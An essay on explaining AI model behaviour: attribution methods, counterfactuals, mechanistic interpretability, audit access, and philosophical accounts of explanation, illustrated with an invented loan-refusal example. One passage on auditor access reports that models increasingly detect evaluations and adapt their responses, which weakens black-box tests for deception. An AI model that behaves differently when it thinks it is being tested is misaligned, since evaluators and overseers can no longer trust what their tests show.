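# When explanations of AI model behaviour are usable by the people they are meant for

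## Explanations of model behaviour and the people who use them

An explanation of AI model behaviour is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, or why it tends to produce certain kinds of output. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such models to make or support decisions about people, yet even the companies that train the largest models do not understand most of their inner workings. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for producing explanations. Those in mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of the field, try to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. The audience of an explanation is the person or automated agent it is meant to serve. An explanation that helps a developer find a fault may not help an applicant understand why a bank turned her down.

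Every explanation pairs a behaviour, which philosophers of science call the explanandum, with the facts offered to account for it, called the explanans. The behaviour may be a single output, as in "Why did the model refuse this loan?", or a pattern across thousands of inputs, as in "Why does the model refuse so many self-employed people?" The facts may concern the applicant's data, the numbers inside the network, the examples the model learned from, or the operator's instructions, so two correct explanations of the same refusal can have no facts in common.

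### The main kinds of explanation

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A lender scores applications with a neural network that has learned to subtract twice the applicant's existing debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds. The lender approves any score of 20 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000 scores 14, so the lender refuses her. Nobody outside the company knows the formula.

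A feature attribution gives each input a number representing its influence on one output. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly from its current value. For this applicant, the gradient is +1 for each extra thousand pounds of income and −2 for each extra thousand pounds of debt. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) treat several widely used methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, as variants of the gradient.

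Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another attribution method, SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Write *v*(*J*, *x*) for the model's average output when the features in the set *J* keep the values they have for applicant *x* and the remaining features vary as they do across all applicants. With *d* features, the SHAP value of feature *j* is

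$$\Phi_j(x) = \sum_{J \subseteq [d]\setminus j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j,x) - v(J,x)\bigr)$$

The SHAP value of feature *j* is the change in the model's average score from fixing *j*, averaged over every order in which the features can be fixed. Suppose the average applicant earns £34,000 and owes £5,000, which gives an average score of 24. Fixing income at this applicant's £30,000 lowers the average by 4, and fixing debt at their £8,000 lowers it by 6. The two SHAP values, −4 and −6, add up to −10, the difference between the applicant's score of 14 and the average of 24.

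An anchor is a short rule that nearly guarantees the output wherever it applies. A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that receive the same output, and the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) looks for the shortest rule that reaches a set minimum precision. "Income of at most £30,000 and debts above £5,000" is a perfect anchor for this refusal, since every such application scores below 20.

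A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. One decision usually has many counterfactuals. The invented lender would have approved an income of £36,000 with the same debts, or debts of £5,000 with the same income. If a £1 change in income counts as the same distance as a £1 change in debt, the nearest approved application has an income of £31,200 and debts of £5,600. Wachter and colleagues doubt that the nearest counterfactual is always the most helpful, because people can change some facts about themselves more easily than others.

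All these methods relate inputs to outputs. Anyone who can query the model often enough can estimate SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals without looking inside it, though computing an exact gradient normally requires access to the network itself.

A mechanistic explanation describes a model's internal parts and how they cause its output. It draws on activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. Single neurons are poor units for such an explanation because, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes, one neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions.

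Sparse autoencoders are one way to find better units. Each is a separate two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. The first layer turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, nearly all of them zero. The second layer rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum, *b* + *Dz*, in which each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the amount of activity in *z*, so the network learns to represent each input with a few of its many features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers label a feature after reading passages of text on which it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the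 label as a hypothesis to be tested on examples that were not used to choose it.

A circuit links features into a chain of causes. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace one in Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer, while a more direct shortcut also operated. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. Much of the evidence for the circuit comes from that experiment, because the circuit diagram describes a simplified replacement for the model. The team got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an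 edit changed the answer through a route that had been inactive until the edit.

A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it behaved as it did, which a language model can write on request or as step-by-step reasoning before its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that these accounts report real causes, since a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how it produced the answer. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations from every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This result only partly answers the doubt, because an explanation can improve prediction without describing the process that produced the answer.

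### Who the audiences are and what they can see

Which of these explanations a person can produce or check depends on their access to the system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call access "black-box" when it lets someone choose inputs, query the system and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the activations, the gradients and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability of each possible next word. They use "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built and deployed the system, including its training data. White-box access does not include that information, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the training data in particular is typically missing. A person may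 also have or lack access to hidden instructions, the text a company places ahead of a user's words to steer a language model, whether or not they have the weights.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, who want to judge interpretability research by what it enables people to do, name five audiences. They differ in what they want from an explanation and in what they can normally see:

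| Audience | Typical aim | Weights and activations | Training data | Hidden instructions | Inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Change training data or a behaviour | Yes, for their own or openly released models | For their own models | For their own products | Yes |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Only if they run the model themselves | Rarely | Yes, and they often write them | Yes, across the application |
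| Domain experts, such as doctors | Check the reasoning in a case | No | No | Rarely | For the cases they handle |
| End users | Trust or override an output | No | No | No | Their own |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes, by agreement | Auditors by querying, policymakers through reports |

The top row includes people with very different access to models. A developer at the company that trained a model can inspect all of it, while a university researcher can do so only if the company has released the weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, so outside safety researchers cannot use them on many of the most powerful models.

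Auditors also get less access and time than their role might suggest. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and have days to work when they might want weeks. Two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, one of the two, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that black-box tests are becoming less useful for detecting deception, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their responses.

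The refused applicant fits awkwardly into the table, since she never used the model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists developers, validators, operators and subjects, and she fits better there, as a subject. A subject may see less than an end user does. She knows what she wrote on the form, but if the lender added records from a credit agency, she can't even see the full input.

Having access to a model's activations doesn't mean being able to understand them. A doctor given a complete file of activations, for example, would learn nothing from it about a patient. Some newer tools try to make activations understandable by turning them into words, and Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. But Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, find that expert auditors are still the main users of interfaces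 built on such techniques, and that few tools for inspecting a model's internals support lay people.

### True, graspable and useful

People call an explanation good because it is true of the model, because its audience can understand it, or because it helps someone decide. Faithfulness is a kind of truth. It is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, because a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with proxy tests, which can give conflicting results. An explanation can also be true of a model without describing its internal workings, such as the explanation that the lender's model would have approved the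 application if the applicant's debts had been £5,000.

People can also find an explanation convincing without understanding it. Herrewijnen and colleagues imagine a diagnosis, written in technical language, that convinces a lay reader even though a doctor spots the flaw in its reasoning.

The refused loan shows that an explanation can have one of these properties and lack others. Suppose the lender writes that unit 17 in the network's second layer had an activation of 0.83 and pushed the score below the threshold. This may be true, but the applicant cannot understand it or act on it. Suppose instead that the lender gives her frequent changes of job as the reason. She would understand this at once, but the network receives no job history, so staying with one employer for five years would leave her score at 14.

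A letter that is useful but neither faithful nor understandable is a more contrived example. The lender blames the applicant's "revolving utilisation ratio", the share of her credit card limit that she has used. The network has no such input, and she does not know the phrase. She guesses that it concerns her card, pays off £3,500, applies again with debts of £4,500 and gets the loan with a score of 21. The letter led her to a better decision, but only by luck. If she had asked the bank for a higher card limit instead, the ratio would have fallen but her score would not have changed. Herrewijnen and colleagues have this sort of risk in mind when they say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

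The counterfactual about debts of £5,000 serves her well in every respect. A letter telling her that she scored 14 against a threshold of 20 would be true and clear, but she couldn't act on it because it omits how income and debt affect the score. How useful each explanation is depends on the reader. The sentence about unit 17 might be perfectly clear to the developer who trained the network, and exactly what he needs to find a fault.

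Writers on explanation disagree about which of these properties an explanation must have. Some say it must rely on facts that its audience can obtain and understand. Others say a mechanism explains a behaviour whether or not anyone can follow it. In line with this, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines its field as the search for causal, falsifiable accounts of what is really in the model. A third group judges an explanation by the decisions it improves.

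Four questions divide the papers on this subject. Must a recipient already know facts that the explanation leaves out? What can she conclude when a claim rests on conditions she cannot observe? Do mechanistic tools help their users predict what a model will do? Which account should she get when the mechanistic one conflicts with the understandable one?

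## The view that an explanation must work through what its users can grasp

The access condition is the claim that information can explain something to someone only if that person can obtain and grasp it. It comes from a dispute in the philosophy of science that long predates explainable AI. The philosopher James Woodward sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Explanation*, where he argues against the idea that everyday explanations work because of laws that the people giving them may never have heard of.

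### Laws, soap bubbles and an inkwell

That idea goes back to Carl Hempel and his deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). On this model an explanation is an argument. Its premises are particular facts *C* and general laws *L*, and its conclusion *E* describes what happened:

$$C_1,\ldots,C_k,\;L_1,\ldots,L_r\;\vdash\;E$$

The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them logically, and the argument must fail if someone deletes the laws.

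In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel holds that a person understands why something happened when she sees that, given the particular facts and the relevant laws, she should have expected it. One of his examples comes from John Dewey, who was washing up when he lifted glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles swelled out from under the rims, stopped, and then shrank back inside. The facts are that the glasses were hotter than the air they trapped and that a soapy film joined their rims to the plate. The laws concern the expansion of gases, the exchange of heat and the elasticity of soap films. Together, the facts and laws imply that the bubbles would grow while the glass warmed the trapped air and shrink as both cooled.

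Not every true generalisation counts as a law. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps to explain why a particular sample of gas expanded, but "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" does not explain why one of its members is bald. Hempel admitted that he had no general way to distinguish the two kinds of statement.

Michael Scriven objected in 1959 that people explain things perfectly well without laws. Suppose you reach for a dictionary, your knee knocks the table, and a bottle of ink tips over and ruins the carpet. If someone asks what happened, you say that you knocked the ink over. Scriven held that this explanation is complete, and that a cave-man could have given it with the same certainty before anyone discovered the laws of elasticity and inertia. You couldn't supply the law if someone asked for it. At best, you could say that a bottle spills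 if you knock the table hard enough, but "hard enough" has no clear meaning apart from the spill.

Hempel replied that anyone who says the ink spilled because a knee hit the table is tacitly claiming a law, that circumstances of this kind generally have effects of this kind. Without that claim, she would only be telling a story in which one event followed the other. He also doubted the cave-man's certainty. A cave-man who assumes that any opaque liquid stains any cloth will wrongly expect mercury to stain a rug. Hempel compared people who can identify causes without knowing any laws to a carpenter who judges the area of a circle accurately by eye but cannot define it mathematically. The mathematics is still relevant to what the carpenter is judging, even though he doesn't know it.

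Woodward calls this defence the hidden structure strategy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes out the missing law: whenever a knee strikes a table on which an inkwell stands, and further conditions *K* hold, the inkwell tips over. *K* stands for the background conditions that the explanation needs but does not state, such as a hard enough blow. Hempel's remarks leave it unclear whether the sentence about the knee implicitly contains this whole argument or only sketches it, in which case one should judge it by how much of the argument it conveys.

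### Railton's ideal text

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, gave up the claim that speakers tacitly assert laws but kept the hidden structure. He imagined an "ideal explanatory text" for each event, containing its whole causal history, with a law-based account of every link, a description of the mechanisms and a derivation of the laws from deeper theory. If time had no beginning, the text would be infinite. He did not expect anyone to write it, but he thought science aims to be able to produce any part of it on demand.

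On this view, a statement explains an event to the extent that it gives information about the text. It does so if someone who did not know the text could use the statement to answer questions about it and so become less uncertain of what it contains. Hempel mentions that a knee, a cat, or a curtain moving in the breeze might have tipped the bottle. If those are the only candidates, "my knee hit the table" rules out every text in which a cat or a curtain tipped the bottle, though it leaves open how hard the knee hit.

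Explanations therefore differ in how much information they give. Railton puts "the muon decayed because it was unstable" near the bottom of the scale, "the Geiger counter is clicking because the rock contains uranium" somewhat higher, and a good textbook treatment far higher. He offers no way to measure this information and concedes that he has no adequate theory of it. David Lewis defends a similar view in *Causal Explanation*, that explaining an event means giving some information about the causes that led up to it.

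Railton says that a statement can supply explanatory information "whether we recognize it as such or not", but his definition still relies on an imaginary reader. He measures information in a "standard context", where this reader understands every concept in the ideal text and in the statement but does not know the text's structure or details. Such a reader knows the vocabulary of physics, which the person who asked about the carpet may not.

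Woodward thinks that the proposal counts too many statements as explanations. In one of his examples, which comes from Railton, someone asks why an atom decayed and is told that the ideal text about the decay is more than 100 words long. This is surely true and rules out all shorter texts, so the proposal counts it as an explanation. Railton considered requiring information about the text's content and not just its form, but he saw that this would exclude too much. Learning that a decay was a matter of chance is helpful, even though it is a fact about the text's form. He therefore tolerated the word count as an explanation of the very lowest grade.

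Woodward adds the case of a bare correlation. If *X* and *Y* are correlated, then probably *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*, or something else causes both. Reporting the correlation therefore narrows down the possible texts, yet most people would deny that a correlation explains anything by itself. Railton can answer that such a report also belongs low on the scale, and he holds that statistics can help explain a deterministic process. He has more trouble with an event that has no cause. Saying that it had no cause would convey everything in its ideal text, and so would count as a perfect explanation.

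The complete text is also a doubtful ideal. An enormously complicated set of physical facts underlies any explanation in economics. Most of these facts are irrelevant, and it would be impossible to compute with all of them together. Woodward asks whether conveying more of them would improve the economist's explanation.

### The argument from access

Woodward's last objection applies to Hempel's tacit laws as much as to Railton's text. It runs in four steps:

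1. Explanations give people understanding, and a theory of explanation should identify the features that enable them to do so.
2. People who explain the spilled ink by the knock, and people who accept that explanation, typically do not know the hidden law or text. Many of them have no concept of a law of nature or of a valid argument.
3. Structure that is hidden from people in this way cannot contribute to their understanding.
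4. The features that make the sentence about the knee an explanation must therefore be ones that can be "known or grasped or recognized by those who use the explanation".

The second step is hard to deny in the ink example. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Woodward puts forward cautiously. He writes that it is "hard to see" how hidden structure could help, and he allows that someone may yet develop the strategy in a way that meets his objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has since replaced his entry with *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, which keeps the inkwell example and the phrase "hidden structure" but leaves the argument from access out of its discussion of Hempel's model.

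### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1986), in *Are Singular Causal Explanations Implicit Covering-Law Explanations?*, proposes that sentences like the one about the knee explain by describing how things could have gone differently, not by relying on a hidden law. "The short circuit caused the fire" means roughly that without the short circuit there would have been no fire. In the same way, a cave-man can understand that the ink would have stayed in the bottle if the knee had missed the table.

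In Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, the idea becomes a general account. An explanation must answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire, whose strength is

$$E=\frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

where *λ* is the charge per unit length, *r* the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ a constant. The formula follows from a law of physics, so Hempel would accept the derivation as an explanation. Woodward stresses something else about it. Anyone who has the formula can see that doubling the charge would double the field and that doubling the distance would halve it. She can also see that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

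This requirement excludes a well-known counterexample to Hempel's account of explanation. A man takes birth control pills, no man who takes them becomes pregnant, and so he does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and arguably rests on a law, but the pills do not explain why he does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

The questions have to be about the right kind of change. A barometer falls before a storm, but changing its reading by hand does not stop the storm. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention, which is a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable and is not correlated with the outcome's other causes. A drop in air pressure is not an intervention on the barometer, because it lowers the reading and also brings the storm by another route.

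An explanation of this kind still needs a generalisation, but the generalisation doesn't have to be a law. It has to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables in it. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a formula that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The formula would fail if a gardener poured on a whole season's water on the last day. It can still explain the plant's height if it holds for more ordinary changes. They write such explanations in a standard form, which fits the refused loan well, with income *I* and debt *D* in thousands of pounds:

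$$I=30,\quad D=8;\qquad \text{score}=I-2D;\qquad \text{so}\quad \text{score}=14$$

The formula is not a law of nature, because the lender could replace it tomorrow, but it still holds when an applicant's income or debts change. The applicant can use it to work out that an income of £36,000 would have brought her score to the required 20.

None of these definitions mentions an audience. Woodward says that an intervention may be a natural process with no human involvement, and the loan score would depend on debt even if nobody knew it. Users matter because of the argument from access. If an explanation gives understanding by answering questions about what would have happened, a person gains that understanding only if she can ask the questions and follow the answers. She must know what each variable stands for, what other values it could have had and roughly how the outcome would have changed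 with it. The applicant knows this about debt but not about the activation of unit 17, since she has no idea what would have made it lower or what else would then have changed. The ink example is easy to follow because its two variables have only two values each: the knee hits the table or misses, and the ink spills or doesn't.

As explanations become deeper, fewer people may be able to use them. Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper when it turns background conditions into explicit variables. Galileo's law, *h* = 4.9*t*², relates the height in metres from which an object falls to the time in seconds that it takes. By this law a stone dropped from 19.6 metres lands after two seconds, but on Mars it would take more than three. Newton's theory covers both cases because the planet's mass and radius are variables in it, so people can use it to answer more questions about what would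 have happened under other conditions. But someone who doesn't know the mass of Mars can't use it to work out the answer for Mars.

### What counts as access

When Woodward writes "known or grasped or recognized", he runs together several abilities that a person can have separately:

| Kind of access | The spilled ink | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Having the information | Someone tells you about the knee | The lender discloses its formula |
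| Understanding it | You know what ink bottles do when they tip | She knows which debts the formula counts |
| Observing the present value of a condition | You can see whether a bottle is open | She can look up what she owes today |
| Computing with it | You can calculate how hard a blow would tip the bottle | She can subtract twice her debts from her income |
| Checking it | You can knock the table again with water in the bottle | She can submit altered figures and see the result |

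Having one ability doesn't guarantee the next. An applicant who can look up exactly what she owes may never have seen the formula, and another might test altered figures without understanding why any of them succeed.

What goes into an explanation depends partly on what its users can calculate. *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward's 1989 essay on the philosopher Wesley Salmon, considers why a gas behaves as it does. One could say that the gas consists of molecules that collide according to Newton's laws. This is true (quantum effects aside), and anyone with some school physics can understand it, but Woodward calls it trivial because it doesn't show how the collisions produce the gas's behaviour. Nobody can follow every molecule, so physicists make general assumptions about the molecules' speeds and the forces between them, and then solve an equation for the gas as a whole.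 They leave out real causes so that they can do the calculation.

Requiring all five kinds of access would be a mistake, though. The cave-man has the information about the knee and understands it, but he cannot calculate anything from mechanics or list the conditions in *K*, and he never measured the force of the blow. If the access condition required people to know every background condition, his explanation would fail it, and the argument from access would lose its main example. The example supports only the requirement that people grasp the cause, the effect and roughly how the effect depends on the cause.

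He can manage without *K* because the ink did spill, so whatever *K* contains must have held on that occasion. Without *K*, he would have more trouble predicting whether the next knock will spill the ink. The question of how much a recipient can conclude without such facts can also be stated mathematically.

### How strong the condition should be

People who accept the access condition may mean quite different things by it. The strongest claim is that without access there is no explanation at all. Woodward's wording suggests this claim, since he is looking for the features that make the sentence about the knee an explanation. But suppose that a cat tipped the bottle in an empty house and left no trace. Anyone who holds the strongest claim must say that the stain has no explanation, whereas most people would say it has one that nobody will ever find.

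A defender of this view could reply that an explanation is something one person gives another, and that nobody has given one in this case. Her disagreement with those who think explanations exist independently of users would then be partly about what the word "explanation" means. She would also have to say for whom a statement is an explanation, because a derivation from mechanics may enlighten a physicist and baffle a caveman. Adding "for this person" would bring her close to a more moderate claim.

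The moderate claim is that someone without access to a piece of information gains no understanding from it. This is a sensible way to treat the ink examples. The cave-man learns something from the sentence about the knee but nothing from the equations of mechanics. Nobody gains any understanding from the cat in the empty house, although it may still be the reason for the stain. Railton could accept this, because he ties understanding to the ability to produce parts of the ideal text and treats what a particular listener takes from a statement as a separate, practical matter.

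He also suggests a weaker requirement, that someone in the community has access. A chemist may not care where her reagents came from, but a cosmologist or a geologist does, and between them scientists can fill in almost any part of the text. This fairly describes how people rely on experts, but it doesn't fit the cave-man, who could explain a spill before there were any physicists to consult. It also doesn't help the refused applicant much. The lender's engineer knows the formula, so someone has access, but the applicant learns nothing until the engineer or a colleague explains it in terms she can use.

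### A reply on behalf of hidden structure

A defender of Hempel or Railton can accept the moderate claim and still insist on the laws. She can argue that an explanation must be true as well as understandable, and that hidden structure may be what makes it true. Hempel's carpenter example illustrates this, since whether the carpenter's estimate is right depends on mathematics he cannot state.

Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, gives the reply in more detail. He asks what makes it true that the outcome would have been different. Adapting an answer from Tim Maudlin, he takes the complete physical state of the world at the time of the cause, changes only the part that concerns the cause, and lets the fundamental laws of physics determine what follows. In the ink example, if the blow is removed and everything else is kept the same, the bottle stays upright. Hall agrees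 with Woodward that explanations need not mention laws, and that sciences such as economics look for invariant relationships instead. But he thinks those relationships hold only because of fundamental laws, which play an essential but indirect role in explanation.

Woodward's third step now looks weaker. If a cat had tipped the bottle a moment before the speaker's knee reached the table, she would blame her knee just as confidently and feel that she understood the spill just as well. But she would be mistaken, and would only seem to understand it. So whether a person understands something can depend on facts hidden from her, even if they are no part of what she grasps.

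Woodward can accept this much. His account already requires the dependence to be real, and in 1986 he distinguished what makes a causal claim true from what entitles a person to assert it. He and Hall still disagree about whether dependence must rest on fundamental laws. The argument from access can't settle that, because it concerns what people understand, but it does count against the idea that their understanding comes from an unknown law.

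The applicant needs an explanation that is both true and understandable. She can understand the explanation that cites debts of £5,000 as easily as the one that cites her changes of job, but only the first is true. That depends on a formula inside a network that she will never see, and she cannot tell which explanation is true by reading them.

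## The view that a mechanism explains whether or not anyone can follow it

Some philosophers would say that the explanation of the refusal is the applicant's income and debts, together with the steps by which the lender's network turned them into a score of 14. On this view, a letter to her only reports the explanation, well or badly. Philosophers call this the ontic conception of explanation ("ontic" means having to do with what exists).

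In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon contrasts the ontic conception of explanation with two rivals. On the ontic conception, explaining an event means fitting it into patterns, often causal ones, that exist in the world regardless of what anyone expects. On the epistemic conception, it means showing that someone with the right information should have expected the event. On the modal conception, it means showing that the event had to happen.

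The three conceptions agree if strict laws determine everything that happens, but they disagree about chance events. Suppose an atom had one chance in a thousand of decaying within the hour, and it decayed. The modal conception leaves the decay unexplained because it did not have to happen, and Hempel's version of the epistemic conception leaves it unexplained because nobody should have expected it. An ontic theorist can explain it by citing the law that gave the atom that chance, however small. Salmon points out that Hempel used both the epistemic and ontic ideas in a single essay, which begins by tying explanation to expectation and ends by describing it as fitting phenomena into a network of laws.

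Other versions of the epistemic conception treat an explanation as information someone transmits or an answer to someone's question. Ontic explanations, by contrast, "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them", in Salmon's words.

### What the word "explains" can mean

Craver (2014) begins *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* with an ambiguity in the word "explain". His example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which a nerve cell sends a signal. A lecturer called Jon explains it to his class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane also explains it, as does the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the membrane's voltage. The picture in Jon's mind explains it too, in a slightly strained sense. But "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" is nonsense, because Jon explains the pulse by lecturing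 about it, while the ions explain it by producing it.

Only the flow of ions could explain anything in a world without minds. Craver thinks we need this sense of "explain" to say that some phenomena have explanations too complex for anyone to understand. He also notes that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity, because it includes the idea of making something clear. English usage alone therefore can't support the argument.

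Povich points out in *Information and Explanation* that people who say "The Hodgkin-Huxley model explains the action potential" name no audience and usually have none in mind. This is puzzling if explaining means conveying information, because the information a statement conveys depends on what the hearer already knows. For example, if you know that either Alice or Bob was at the scene of a crime, you can conclude from "Alice was not at the scene of the crime" that Bob was. If Carol might have been there too, you still have two suspects.

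Povich solves the puzzle by distinguishing an explanation *to* someone, which depends on that person's knowledge, from an explanation *simpliciter* (without qualification), which depends on everything the scientific community knows. This preserves the ordinary remark about the model, but the remark still relies on somebody's background knowledge, so it supports the ontic conception less than it first appears to. Povich says he doesn't mean that explanations are things in the world, and he reads Craver as having backed away from the extreme version of that claim.

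### Telling good explanations from bad ones

Craver wants a theory of explanation to distinguish explaining from other scientific achievements, such as describing and predicting, and to account for what makes one explanation better than another. His main argument is that this requires studying what texts, diagrams or mental pictures describe, as well as their form. The argument doesn't depend on how people use the word "explanation".

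Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from air into water, but not why it bends. Similarly, Hodgkin and Huxley's equations described very accurately how the membrane's conductance changed, but not why. To explain the changes, scientists had to discover channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage.

Being able to predict something is also not enough to explain it. *Model and World* (Povich, 2017) discusses a standard example. Given the angle of the sun, you can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Although the algebra doesn't show it, only the first calculation explains its result, because the pole casts the shadow and the shadow has no effect on the pole.

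The same mistake is possible with the loan. If people in certain postcodes tend to owe more, an outsider might predict most of the lender's refusals from postcodes. Postcodes would still be the wrong explanation, because the network has no postcode input.

These examples are convincing against the view that logical form or successful prediction is enough for an explanation. They don't count against Woodward, who would agree about the flagpole because changing the length of its shadow doesn't change the pole. Craver shows that an explanation must describe the right structure in the world, but this doesn't settle whether someone must also be able to grasp it.

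### How mechanistic interpretability adopted the view

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, place mechanistic interpretability in the branch of explainable AI that produces explanations for theorists rather than non-specialists. They say it aims to find mechanisms as Craver and others describe them, which are parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon.

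In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi turn this goal into a definition, under which a valid explanation in the field must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation concerns only the neural network. A language model returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. A chatbot also needs a rule for choosing one, and it may have a search tool or a second model. The definition excludes explanations of that whole system, including those based on reading the model's written reasoning.

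"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to real things inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine an explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This gives a sequence of causes but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. "Causal-mechanistic" means that the explanation traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a causal-mechanistic explanation of why a heated metal rod expands would say that its atoms vibrate more and move further apart, not just that all metals expand when heated.

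"Falsifiable" means the explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The circuit for the capital of Texas meets this requirement, because swapping the Texas features for California ones might have left the answer unchanged.

None of the four terms refers to an audience. An explanation has to match the "ur-explanation", Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for the network's own computations over its learned representations. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

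Suppose the lender's network works in thousands of pounds. It subtracts the applicant's debt of 8 from her income of 30 to get 22, then subtracts the debt again to get 14. Someone who says that it doubles the debt to 16 and subtracts once will predict every score correctly but describe the wrong computation. The applicant has no reason to care about the difference, but an engineer who wants to edit the network might care a great deal.

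Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the existence of an ur-explanation with a version of the "no miracles" argument for believing scientific theories. It would be a miracle for a network to do well on unseen data without having captured some real structure. Similarly, an explanation that predicts the network's activations in layer after layer is probably close to the truth. The argument depends on how good those predictions are, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

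### Choosing between two mechanisms

Meeting the definition doesn't settle which explanation to believe. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms that both seemed valid. The paper proposes choosing between such explanations by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

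Some of the virtues come from probability theory. An explanation *E* is accurate if it makes the observed data probable. It also has a virtue called co-explanation if it connects observations that would otherwise seem separate:

$$\text{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\ldots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

Suppose that, under *E*, a single switch controls two outputs and is on half the time. Each output is then on with probability ½, and both are on together with probability ½. If each output had its own independent switch, also on half the time, both would be on together with probability ¼. The ratio of ½ to ¼ is 2, so the co-explanation is log₂ 2, or one bit.

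Other virtues come from philosophers of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three the most important for choosing between valid explanations. Simplicity is one. Fruitfulness is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. The third is being hard to vary, which they define with a measure of complexity *k*:

$$hv(E)=\log P(x\mid E)-k(E)$$

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this value. Adding "except for applicants born on a Tuesday" to the lender's formula lowers the value, because it makes the formula longer without improving its fit to the data.

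By these standards, current methods have weaknesses. Some features found by sparse autoencoders barely affect the model's output, so researchers can adjust them freely to fit the data. Circuits explain causes well, but researchers usually study them one at a time and seldom find general principles across circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher minimum. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

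### If being understood were the test

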